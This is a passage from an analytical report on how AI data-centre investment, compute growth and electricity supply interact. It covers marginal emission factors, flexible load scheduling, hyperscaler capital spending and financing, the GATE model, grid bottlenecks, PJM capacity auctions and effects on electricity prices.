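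With only two or three plants in each group, one plant returning from a long repair could shift the result. The estimate for December 2021 in Oklahoma implies that emissions rose roughly 24-fold, so the plants must have been almost idle in the baseline. Natural gas also became much more expensive in 2021, which helped coal plants compete but may not have helped the close and distant ones equally. Choi considered other sources of demand, including cryptocurrency mines and a Microsoft campus, and judged them too small or too late to explain the increase. But Choi had no data on Google's own power use and inferred the training dates from public announcements.

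The results also depend on how the analysis is set up. In Oklahoma, the effect is significant at the 5% level only in December when measured as a percentage change, but in the other three months when measured in tonnes. An earlier poster, Choi's *Hidden Environmental Footprints of AI Training*, reported higher emissions from gas plants between January and April 2023, which the thesis treats as the period before training. The thesis also doesn't measure whether plants elsewhere on the grid cut their output in response. Its method is useful for finding the plants that respond to a data centre, but its tonnage estimates shouldn't be used in a feedback model.

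### Why cheap hours can be dirty

Some AI work, particularly training, can wait, so a data centre can move part of its electricity use to cheaper hours. This often lowers emissions, because strong wind or sunshine reduces prices. *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling* (Mazumder and Sang, 2026) simulated a grid with 2,000 connection points and found that flexible jobs moved to low-price hours, which typically had high renewable output.

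But electricity can also be cheap because a coal plant has spare capacity. Suppose a data centre moves 100 megawatt-hours of demand from the evening to the early morning. In the evening, a gas turbine that costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run and emits 500 g/kWh would have met that demand. In the early morning, a coal plant that costs $25 per megawatt-hour and emits 950 g/kWh meets it instead. The move saves $2,500 and adds 45 tonnes of CO2.

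In *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (2026), Senga, Wang and Knittel studied this effect in three US regions that account for 82% of the country's projected data-centre demand in 2030. The first version was a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*. Their capacity expansion model finds the cheapest set of power plants and lines to meet demand, so flexibility could change the mix of plants as well as how they run. In the most flexible case, data centres could shift up to 20% of their load by up to 24 hours.

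| Region | Wind and solar share | Change in system cost | CO2 without flexibility → with it (million tonnes) | Change in CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | −5.3% | 149.7 → 92.0 | −38.5% |
| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | −4.6% | 280.6 → 292.4 | +4.2% |
| Western states | 33% | −2.8% | 237.0 → 232.8 | −1.8% |

Moving load out of peak hours flattens the demand that wind and solar leave for other plants. This makes wind and solar more valuable, because more demand falls in the hours when they produce. It also helps coal plants, which are expensive to turn up and down. In the Mid-Atlantic, the effect on coal was stronger. Some coal plants closed, but those that stayed open ran more, and average coal utilisation rose from 50% to 59%. In Texas, this flexibility led to more wind farms and fewer coal plants.

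The Texas result depends heavily on those closures. When Senga and colleagues prevented coal plants from retiring in their model, the drop in emissions shrank from 38.5% to 3.3%. When they made wind and solar 30% more expensive, the renewable share fell to 21% and flexibility increased emissions by up to 5%. In the Mid-Atlantic, a carbon price of just $10 per tonne turned the 4.2% increase into a 4.1% decrease. The effect of flexibility therefore depends on what else can be built and closed, and we can infer little about one region from the result in another.

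The model assumes a single planner, no cost for delaying computing work, and no limit on how much new capacity developers can build by the model year. The last assumption probably biases the results most in favour of Texas, because its result requires so much new wind power. In the Mid-Atlantic, the projected growth in data-centre load by 2030 added 47 million tonnes a year, about four times as much as flexible timing did.

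### The dispute over long-run factors

The argument for long-run factors is that a data centre lasts for many years, while a short-run factor assumes that nobody ever builds a power plant in response to the added demand. The objection is that nobody can observe a long-run factor. It compares two futures, at least one of which never happens, so it has to be estimated from a model's forecast of what companies will build.

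Forecasts can disagree even about which energy source will dominate new capacity, depending on the prices they assume. In Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), solar and wind make up most of the capacity added in 2035 if market conditions favour clean power. If gas is cheap and clean plants are more expensive, gas dominates and emissions rise above the baseline.

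Policy assumptions matter as much. The Cambium projections that Gagnon and colleagues document include US policies as of August 2024. In them, tax credits for clean power never phase out, and federal rules effectively force coal plants to close after 2032. Congress cut back the credits for wind and solar in July 2025. Latitude Media's *US emissions jumped in 2025 as more coal met power demand* reports that the Energy Department also ordered eight coal plants to stay open past their planned retirement dates, which had a modest effect on emissions. Cambium's long-run rates are therefore probably too low for a data centre that opens now.

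Other limits apply to AI in particular. Gagnon and colleagues caution that their rates are less accurate for larger loads. The projections also leave out planned gas plants on data-centre sites, and they assume that the system as a whole minimises costs, which companies with their own interests may not do. The long-run rates do suit data centres in one respect, because the team calculated them by raising demand in every hour, which is close to how a training site uses power.

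Despite these problems, the short-run factor is not a safe substitute. Researchers are still working out how to identify which plant would respond to extra demand, as Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge, and even a perfect short-run figure would be wrong for a load that lasts 15 years. It makes more sense to treat the long-run factor as a scenario, state its assumptions about fuel prices, policy and construction, and give a range. For the 100 MW data centre, a range of 150 to 900 g/kWh would mean 0.13 to 0.79 million tonnes a year. Much of this wide range reflects real uncertainty about which plants will open and close.

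### Carbon intensity in a feedback model

A model that multiplies AI's electricity use by a fixed average carbon intensity assumes that demand doesn't affect that intensity. We can calculate the effect from the grid's marginal carbon intensity. If the average is C and the marginal intensity is M, a 1% rise in total demand raises emissions by M/C percent, so the average changes by about (M/C − 1) percent.

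If average intensity (C) is 350 grams per kilowatt-hour and marginal intensity (M) is 900, a 1% rise in demand raises emissions by 2.6% and average intensity by about 1.6%. If M later falls to 150, the same extra demand leaves emissions 0.4% higher than without it, but average intensity about 0.6% lower. Extra demand can therefore switch from raising average intensity to lowering it as new plants open. A government that tracks only grams per kilowatt-hour would then see an improvement even though the new load had increased total emissions. The model has to let M change over time, with a delay that matches how long plants take to build.

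The link is also weak if data centres use a small share of the grid's electricity. Where they account for a tenth of demand, a 1% increase in their load raises average carbon intensity by about 0.16% in the short run. To produce a loop gain of even −0.1, companies and governments would have to cut AI investment by more than 0.6% for every 1% rise in carbon intensity. If a company uses the contract-based figure to make decisions and that figure stays at zero, a dirtier grid won't lead it to cut investment to meet its own climate targets.

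## How investment becomes compute, and how power supply limits it

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so the growth of compute depends heavily on what they spend. Their spending has grown much faster than the cash their businesses bring in, which makes them rely more on lenders. They also need chips and electricity to arrive on time.

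### Where the money comes from

In April 2026 the IEA put the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies at over $400 billion for 2025 and expected it to rise 75% in 2026. Spending has grown roughly as expected. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion from just four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. These companies have also raised their full-year forecasts since January.

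| Company | 2026 forecast in January ($ billion) | 2026 forecast in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The companies have not so far given spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, a smaller percentage rise than this year's.

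The companies can no longer pay for all this out of current income. Epoch AI found that the five largest spenders' cash capital expenditure has grown by about 70% per year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown by only 23%. It projected that capital expenditure would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures fit that projection. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, was negative in that quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Over twelve months, the four companies' free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They still report profits because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip or building over its useful life.

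Outside lenders are filling the funding gap, sometimes well before the revenue exists. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Separate project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of computing capacity.

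Suppliers made these loans safer for lenders. Broadcom, which benefits when Google deploys more TPUs, guaranteed most of the chip debt, and Google backed the data-centre rents. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The guarantee explains only part of this difference, because lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last.

### What a gigawatt costs and what it earns

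Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a slightly higher estimate from the manufacturer Foxconn for sites that use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Anthropic's loans point to a similar cost, at about $34 billion per gigawatt for chips and $11 billion for buildings.

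A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh of electricity, which costs $0.7 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour. The table compares that bill with the other main costs, assuming that the hardware lasts five years, the buildings last twenty, and the owner pays 6% interest on an average debt of half the original cost.

| Cost of one gigawatt | Calculation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
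| Chips, servers and networking | 30 ÷ 5 | 6.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | 14 ÷ 20 | 0.7 |
| Interest | 6% of 22 | 1.3 |
| Electricity | 8.76 TWh × $80 per MWh | 0.7 |
| Total | | 8.7 |

Electricity accounts for about 8% of the total annual cost of a one-gigawatt data center. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the investment firm Bernstein assumes a higher electricity price of $150 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the annual electricity bill rises to $1.3 billion, or 14% of the total. If the site runs at 60% of full power on average and pays $80 per megawatt-hour, the share falls to 5%.

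Few companies publish both their revenue and their computing capacity, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison. Its revenue had passed $25 billion a year by February 2026, shortly after its capacity reached 1.9 GW, so it earned about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. That revenue has to cover staff and training new models as well as the costs in the table. Doubling the price of electricity would cost OpenAI roughly 5% of its revenue.

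The price of electricity hardly restrains compute because electricity makes up only 8% of the cost of computing, so doubling its price raises that cost by 8%. Chip rents rose by 30% in early 2026 while use kept growing. To raise the cost of computing by as much, electricity would have to become nearly five times as expensive. In the illustrative price loop described earlier, a 1% rise in the electricity price was assumed to cut AI investment by 0.2%. For that to happen, demand for computing would have to fall by 2.5% for each 1% rise in its cost, so the real response is probably weaker.

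A year's delay in getting electricity costs much more than the electricity itself. Suppose a company has the chips and the building, but the power arrives a year late. The company loses one of the hardware's five useful years, worth $6 billion, and pays $2.6 billion in interest on the whole $44 billion. The total loss of $8.6 billion is more than twelve years of electricity bills. To avoid it, the company could afford to pay nearly $200 more per megawatt-hour for five years, on top of the original $80.

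If the company has not bought anything yet, it loses only the year's margin. At OpenAI's average revenue, that is about $4.3 billion before the costs of staff and model development, which would still justify paying almost $100 more per megawatt-hour. The true loss could be smaller, because chips improve every year and a company that buys later gets more computing for its money. Some customers will also still be there when the site opens, though others will have gone to a competitor. An introduction to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reposted by Longport, calls slowness "more fatal" than expense. For the same reason, some developers pay extra for on-site gas plants that let them start sooner.

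### The revenue loop

In the revenue loop, investment buys compute, compute makes AI models more capable, customers pay for those capabilities, and the revenue attracts more investment. The evidence is good for the first two steps and weaker for the last two.

Growth in compute can be worked out from growth in spending:

compute growth = spending growth × growth in performance per dollar

Capital expenditure is growing 1.7-fold per year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so purchases of computing power should grow 2.5-fold per year. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales, although capital expenditure also includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. If spending grows by only 37% in 2027 and performance per dollar improves at the same rate as before, growth in compute purchases will slow to about twofold.

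Researchers have measured the next step, from compute to model performance, in detail. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to training experiments, predict a model's performance quite accurately from the compute used to train it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) cites estimates that it halves every 9 to 16 months. But scaling laws are little help in predicting how much customers will pay for better performance.

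Revenue has grown along with capability. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first months of 2026 and had passed $47 billion by May. Compute affects revenue partly by limiting how much service a provider can sell. A computing expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says that ten times as much use costs a provider roughly ten times as much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic lacked the servers to keep up with demand, which left paying customers facing usage limits and outages. With more compute, it could have sold more of the same service. It is harder to tell how much of the growth came from better models, because products and marketing also changed.

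The last step, from revenue back to investment, works mainly through expectations. OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion per gigawatt leaves $5.6 billion after $0.7 billion for electricity and $6.7 billion a year to replace worn-out hardware and buildings. If the company had no other costs and reinvested everything, it could expand its capacity by 13% per year. Its capacity actually tripled in 2025, so nearly all the money for growth must have come from investors and business partners who expected revenue to rise. If revenue per gigawatt doubled, reinvestment alone could support growth of about 42%, so how much outside money the loop requires depends heavily on earnings.

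Expected revenue also guides spending at companies with large established businesses. Amazon defended its spending in October by telling investors that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Meta acknowledged that its Muse model is expensive to run, but expects to make it profitable by improving its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Both companies are buying hardware now based on those forecasts.

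### The GATE model

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) expresses this loop in equations and simulates the world economy as AI takes over more work. The model calculates investment from the economic benefits that AI is expected to bring.

The first equation tracks the stock of computing hardware, Q:

change in Q per year = I × H − δ × Q

I is investment in new hardware, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, about 30%. Multiplying the stock, Q, by software efficiency, S, gives effective compute, C = Q × S. Spending on research raises H and S, with diminishing returns as they approach technical limits.

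Effective compute then determines what share of work tasks AI can perform. Between a lower threshold and the point of full automation, this share rises with the logarithm of compute. If the two points lie five factors of ten apart, each tenfold increase in compute automates another fifth of the remaining work. AI also adds "digital workers" to the automated tasks. The model combines human and digital labour with capital (K) and a fixed resource such as land (F) to calculate output:

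Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the combined labour input, A is the general level of technology, and α and μ set the importance of capital and the fixed resource. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise households' benefit over time. Higher output leaves more to invest in compute, which completes the feedback loop.

GATE makes fast hardware growth more expensive by including adjustment costs, which represent bottlenecks in chip production. With illustrative parameters (an exponent of 3 and a time scale of one year), adding as much hardware in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times as much per unit as adding it very slowly, and adding twice the existing stock costs 4.3 times as much.

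Energy plays almost no part. GATE has no electricity price, grid or power plants, and it doesn't calculate emissions. The only explicit energy constraint is a ceiling on the heat that computing can release into the environment:

usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q/L)

The ceiling, L, is 2 × 10³⁸ operations per year, the amount that extremely efficient chips could perform with 1% of the solar energy reaching Earth. That is over 300 million times the roughly 6 × 10²⁹ operations per year that the approximately 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform. The ceiling has no practical effect on the next few decades of electricity planning. Epoch AI lists electricity supply among the constraints it would like to add.

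In the model from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Actual AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 1% of world output. The gap barely narrowed when Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors ignore much of the benefit of research. When they also assumed that investors face a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, optimal investment fell to about 15% of output. They take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they say that they can't fully explain the gap and that the model may be missing something investors can see.

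GATE is more useful for showing how the loop behaves than for predicting its size. GATE's planner invests long before AI produces much, as real lenders have done, and doubts about the final payoff cut its investment by more than a third. Adding a power sector to the model could show whether electricity shortages have a comparable effect.

### Comparing the bottlenecks

Chips are useless without electricity and buildings, so the scarcest input sets the limit:

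compute in operation = the smallest of (chips delivered, chips the power supply can run, chips the buildings can hold)

Money helps with all three, but at different speeds. A company can also escape a shortage by building elsewhere, unless the shortage is worldwide.

| Limit | Reported wait or shortage | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many jurisdictions | Varies by region and utility |
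| Gas turbines | Around five years | Worldwide |
| Transformers | Four to five years | Reported for the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 | Worldwide |
| Finance | No clear shortage for leading companies | Tighter for smaller borrowers |

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that a site can use it. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the wait for a transformer used to be 24 to 30 months. Nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, which the institute attributes to shortages of power equipment. In Ohio, the utility AEP has stopped connecting new data centres. The magazine Works in Progress considers the grid connection the main bottleneck in the United States. The median wait to connect a new power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to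 55 months.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of power rather than chips, according to the newsletter ruima. He was also referring to a lack of finished buildings near a power supply, so the shortage he described includes slow construction as well as limited electricity. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion, or about 3%, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In this case a physical delay directly reduced investment, although Microsoft didn't say whether power, construction or chips had caused the delay.

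Others, including Epoch AI in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), think power is a smaller obstacle. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarizes the views of Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who expects the United States to add 20 GW a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. Patel thinks memory and the chips that do the calculations will be scarcer than power. Electricity is a small share of AI companies' costs, which supports this view because they can afford power sources that most other customers would find too expensive.

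Epoch AI found that the output of AI chips in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and by advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. A company short of power in Ohio can look for a site in Texas, but it can't avoid a worldwide memory shortage by moving.

Whether 20 GW a year is enough depends on how fast demand grows. Anthropic estimated that the American AI sector will need at least 50 GW by 2028. If the United States hosted half of the world's roughly 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, it would have to add about 12 GW a year to reach that figure, well below Patel's 20 GW. If power needs instead keep growing by 80% a year, it would have to add 12 GW in 2026, 22 GW in 2027 and 39 GW in 2028. Patel's 20 GW a year would then be enough in 2026, slightly too little in 2027 and only about half of what is needed in 2028.

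Power already determines where companies can build data centers and often when they can open them. Through 2027, however, memory is at least as likely to limit the world's total compute, because the memory shortage affects every site. Power could become the tighter limit once memory supply recovers, particularly if demand keeps growing at its recent rate. Companies also have few other places where they could build on a large scale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW equals about 25% of all generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. China's grid has more spare capacity, but the country is short of efficient chips.

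How much finance limits growth depends on who is borrowing. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and lack the income of Amazon or Google. Based on Anthropic's loans, however, Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers. The free cash flow figures make that less certain for 2027, when the largest companies may all have to borrow much more at once.

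### If investors lose confidence

A fall in confidence would first show up in share prices and interest rates. If a company borrows the full $44 billion for a one-gigawatt site, one extra percentage point of interest costs it $440 million a year at first, as much as paying $50 more per megawatt-hour for electricity. AI investment is therefore much more sensitive to lenders' confidence than to ordinary changes in the price of power.

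A weak share price doesn't necessarily lead to lower spending. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss* that Amazon's shares fell after its third-quarter results, but the company still plans to spend more in 2027. Smaller companies that depend on new loans would have to react sooner. Supplier guarantees could also spread a customer's financial problems to the companies that supply it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion, probably while its own chip sales were falling.

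Electricity demand would respond slowly to a fall in AI sales. Most of the cost of an existing data centre is sunk, so the owner will keep it running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. At $13 billion of revenue per gigawatt, sales could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity bill. Much future spending is also under contract. At the end of September 2026, Google had purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in obligations that were mostly leases yet to begin.

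Suppose AI data centres draw 30 GW and companies add 20 GW a year, with each site taking two years to build. If investors halve their new commitments today, the sites under construction still open, and demand reaches 70 GW after two years as planned. In the third year companies add only 10 GW, so demand reaches 80 GW, 11% below the planned 90 GW. Utilities that built for 90 GW would have spare capacity, and they could have missed the cut in investment because demand kept rising as planned for the first two years.

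Electricity demand could respond faster if companies stopped buying chips for buildings that were already open. It would then level off within months, but it would fall only if owners switched off chips or retired them without replacing them. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and some of those orders may be easier to cancel than a half-finished building.

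### The strength and speed of the link

The link from investment to compute is positive. At $44 billion per gigawatt, each extra $1 billion buys about 23 MW of server capacity, which can use up to 0.2 TWh a year. If suppliers can meet every order at the same price, a 1% rise in spending buys 1% more compute. During shortages, some of the extra money only raises prices. In the GATE illustration where a year's hardware purchases equal the existing stock, 1% more spending buys only about 0.6% more new hardware. In a region with no power left to connect, extra spending adds nothing to the compute in operation.

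Chips can be running in a finished building within months. A new site takes longer, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that developers have taken some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Waiting for a transformer, a turbine or a grid connection can delay a project by more than five years, which is as long as many AI chips stay in service.

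## How data-centre demand changes electricity prices and power-plant investment

Developers can finish a data centre in under two years, while a power plant often takes longer and then runs for decades. Whether anyone builds a plant depends on how much its owner expects to earn and for how long. In the United States, that income comes from wholesale prices, capacity auctions and regulated rates, and many regions combine them.

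### Wholesale prices and regulated rates

In a wholesale market, the grid operator pays every plant it dispatches the price offered by the most expensive one, as Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) explain in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. A new customer can therefore raise the price for everyone. Suppose a region buys 10,000 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour, and a new 100 MW data centre requires a plant that charges $32. The data centre pays $3,200 an hour, and the other customers together pay $20,000 an hour more. The extra money goes to the owners of existing plants, and the prospect of earning it encourages others to build new ones.

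Elsewhere, a utility owns the plants and a state commission decides how much it may collect from customers:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (value of plants and lines × allowed return)

A $1 billion plant with a 30-year life and an allowed return of 7% adds about $103 million to bills in its first year, excluding fuel costs. Because the utility profits from what it builds, a forecast of new data centres gives it a reason to propose more plants and lines. The commission must judge whether the forecast is sound. Investor-owned utilities asked for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. Ageing equipment and storm damage account for part of that.

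### Capacity auctions in PJM

Some plants run for only a few hours a year, and electricity sales alone may not keep them open. The grid operator PJM therefore also pays plants for being available. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve and holds an auction for the total. These payments cover only a plant's accredited capacity, the part that PJM expects to work when the system is under most stress.

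The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the capacity bought beyond forecast peak demand.

| Year of delivery (June to May) | Price ($ per MW per day) | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 (cap) | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 (cap) | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 (cap) | 14.7% |

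The latest auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years. PJM (2026) said it could still serve everyone, but with thinner reserves and more risk. The capacity it bought was worth $16.4 billion at the auction price. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions, to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

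An elevenfold rise in PJM's capacity price has brought in very little new supply. According to PJM, new plants and upgrades added nearly 2,700 MW in the auction for 2026/27, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400 MW. They added 774 MW in the next auction and 525 MW in the latest.

Timing explains much of this, because PJM held the July auction only 23 months before the delivery year, so nobody could have ordered a gas turbine in response to the price and had it running in time. The payment is also guaranteed for only one year. For PJM's reference gas plant, the capped price comes to about $94,000 a year per megawatt installed. If a plant costs $2 million per megawatt to build and investors need 10% of that each year, or $200,000, the payment covers less than half of what they need.

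PJM acknowledges in its report that the cap may also discourage building. It agreed a price floor and cap with the governors of its 13 states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to protect both customers and investors. Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* estimates that the latest price would have been $555 without the cap. For 2028/29, most of that extra money would have gone to existing plants. The cap could do more harm in later years if developers come to expect governments to step in whenever prices are high enough to pay for a new plant.

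PJM is now trying to offer investors longer commitments. In June 2026 it began matching large customers with plant developers for contracts that often last ten years or more. It also asked FERC to approve a "backstop" auction to fill the capacity shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM estimates that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038. Under a further proposal, "connect and manage", new data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to cut their electricity use when supplies are short.

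### How long new supply takes

The middle column of the table gives the construction times that Lee, Agustin and colleagues (2026) assumed in *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads*. The last column lists delays that can add to these times.

| Asset | Construction (years) | Other delays |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1 | Permits, local opposition, stalled federal approvals |
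| Batteries | 1 | Grid connection |
| Wind | 3 | As for solar, and often a need for new lines |
| Gas | 3 | Turbine deliveries, now five to seven years |
| Transmission | 3 | Permits and scarce transformers |
| Coal | 5 | Little interest from investors |
| Nuclear | 6 | No commercial record yet for small reactors |

Solar farms and batteries are the quickest to build, but solar does little to relieve a capacity shortage. It makes up 1% of the accredited capacity in PJM's latest auction, because it produces little or nothing in many of the hours when the system is most likely to run short of power. Gas plants can run at any hour, but manufacturers have few turbines left to sell for delivery this decade.

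Lee and colleagues tested how much build times matter on a synthetic grid with 123 connection points that resembles Texas's. Their capacity expansion model runs from 2025 to 2031, when data centres account for 17.5% of consumption and newly electrified oil refineries for 4.7%. If gas plants take three years to build, the model adds 55.7 GW of gas, 35.6 GW of solar and 19.2 GW of batteries. It adds no wind, and transmission capacity grows by only about 1%.

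When gas plants take four years to build instead of three, the model shifts construction towards wind and greatly expands transmission. A gas plant near a city needs no long transmission line, and if it takes three years to build, it can open as soon as a distant wind farm. If it takes four, the wind farm and its line are ready a year earlier, which matters because the model applies a $5,000 penalty for every megawatt-hour of unmet demand. Even when gas plants take six years, the model builds no coal or nuclear plants.

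When Lee and colleagues set every build time to zero, the model built 59.5 GW of gas, 21.7 GW of wind and only 4.7 GW of solar, along with 42 GW of transmission. The main result therefore includes solar largely because it is quick to build. Even with that solar, the model runs existing coal and gas plants increasingly close to their limits until the first new gas plants open in 2028.

The result depends on transmission lines being ready in three years. In July PJM reported that late transmission upgrades had significantly reduced the power that some of its areas can import. If lines were delayed along with turbines, distant wind would lose its advantage, and solar and batteries near cities would probably gain. The model also uses exact future demand, which no investor knows.

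### Why an investor might stop building

New supply can lag behind demand even without shortages of equipment. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model an investor whose new plants reduce the price that its existing plants earn. In their model of Texas, the price settles where demand equals supply:

I × F₁(P) + X × F₂(P) = S

S is the supply of generating capacity. I is what ordinary customers would use at the starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour, and X is the same for data centres. F₁ and F₂ are the fractions of that demand that remain when the price is P:

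F₁ = (70 − P)/40 and F₂ = ((150 − P)/120)²

Both equal 1 at $30. Ordinary customers stop buying altogether at $70 and data centres at $150. Ordinary demand starts at 55 GW and grows by 3% a year, while data-centre demand starts at 8 GW and grows by an average of 6 GW a year.

In Crosier and colleagues' model, data centres and power plants open at random times. About 26 data centres open in an average year, and their sizes vary widely around an average of 225 MW. The first set of 1,000 simulations added power plants at roughly the recent rate in Texas, about 5.8 GW a year, including ten gas plants, forty solar farms and ten wind farms. The price after six years averaged $33.43, with a standard deviation of $5.87.

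They then put all the supply in the hands of one investor, who chooses how hard to work on new plants. More effort makes the next plant likely to arrive sooner but costs increasingly more. In the simplest version of the model, the best choice follows this rule:

building rate = value of the portfolio with one more plant − its value without that plant

If the difference is negative, the investor builds nothing. At the starting values, for example, another gigawatt would lower the price by about $0.66 and earn $29,300 an hour. But the investor's other 63 GW would earn $41,800 less, so total revenue would fall by $12,500 an hour even if the new plant were free.

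Growing demand eventually makes building worthwhile even for an investor who already owns power plants. After six years without new supply, the equation gives a price of about $50. Another gigawatt would then earn $49,800 an hour but reduce the earnings of the investor's other plants by $27,900. The investor would gain $21,900 an hour, less than half of what one with no other plants would earn from the same project.

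If the investor builds at the rate that maximises its own profit, the price still rises from $30 to about $46–49 in six years, only about $1–4 less than if nothing were built. Solving the equation for supply gives roughly 3 to 10 GW of new capacity at these prices, compared with about 35 GW at the recent rate.

Two assumptions make the investor build too little. First, the model's investor considers how much a new plant would reduce the income of existing ones, whereas Texas has many competing owners, and a newcomer doesn't care about the others' losses. Second, the model stops counting revenue after year six, so a plant that opens in year five earns a single year's income, although a real one would run for decades. Competing developers still worry about falling prices, because their rivals may build at the same time, but they would keep building until the expected price no longer covered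 the cost of a new plant. They would therefore stop much later than the investor in the model.

The demand curves have the opposite problem, because they make customers cut consumption far too much when prices rise. At $50, ordinary customers in the model halve their consumption and data centres cut theirs by 31%. Yet a $20 increase would add only about $175 million a year to the costs of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, or 2% of the total estimated earlier. If customers cut back less, the same shortage of supply would push prices well above $50. The figure of $46–49 is therefore a poor forecast for Texas, but the model shows why high prices alone don't guarantee enough new plants.

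### Whether data centres raise other people's bills

Wholesale prices make up only part of a customer's bill. Much of the rest pays for power lines and other equipment whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity flows through it:

average price = fixed costs ÷ electricity sold + cost of energy per unit

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year, has fixed costs of $600 million and pays $40 per megawatt-hour for energy. Its average price is $100 per megawatt-hour. A new data centre then adds 1 TWh of annual demand, which raises the cost of energy to $42. Because the system has spare capacity, fixed costs stay the same and are spread over 11 TWh, so the average price falls to about $96.50.

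If the system has no spare capacity, the utility needs new plants and lines costing $150 million a year, and scarcity raises the cost of energy to $50 per megawatt-hour. The average price increases to about $118. In general, new demand lowers the average price if the extra cost of serving each new megawatt-hour, including any increase in what other customers pay for energy, is below the existing average. In the example, this extra cost is $62 per megawatt-hour with spare capacity and $300 without.

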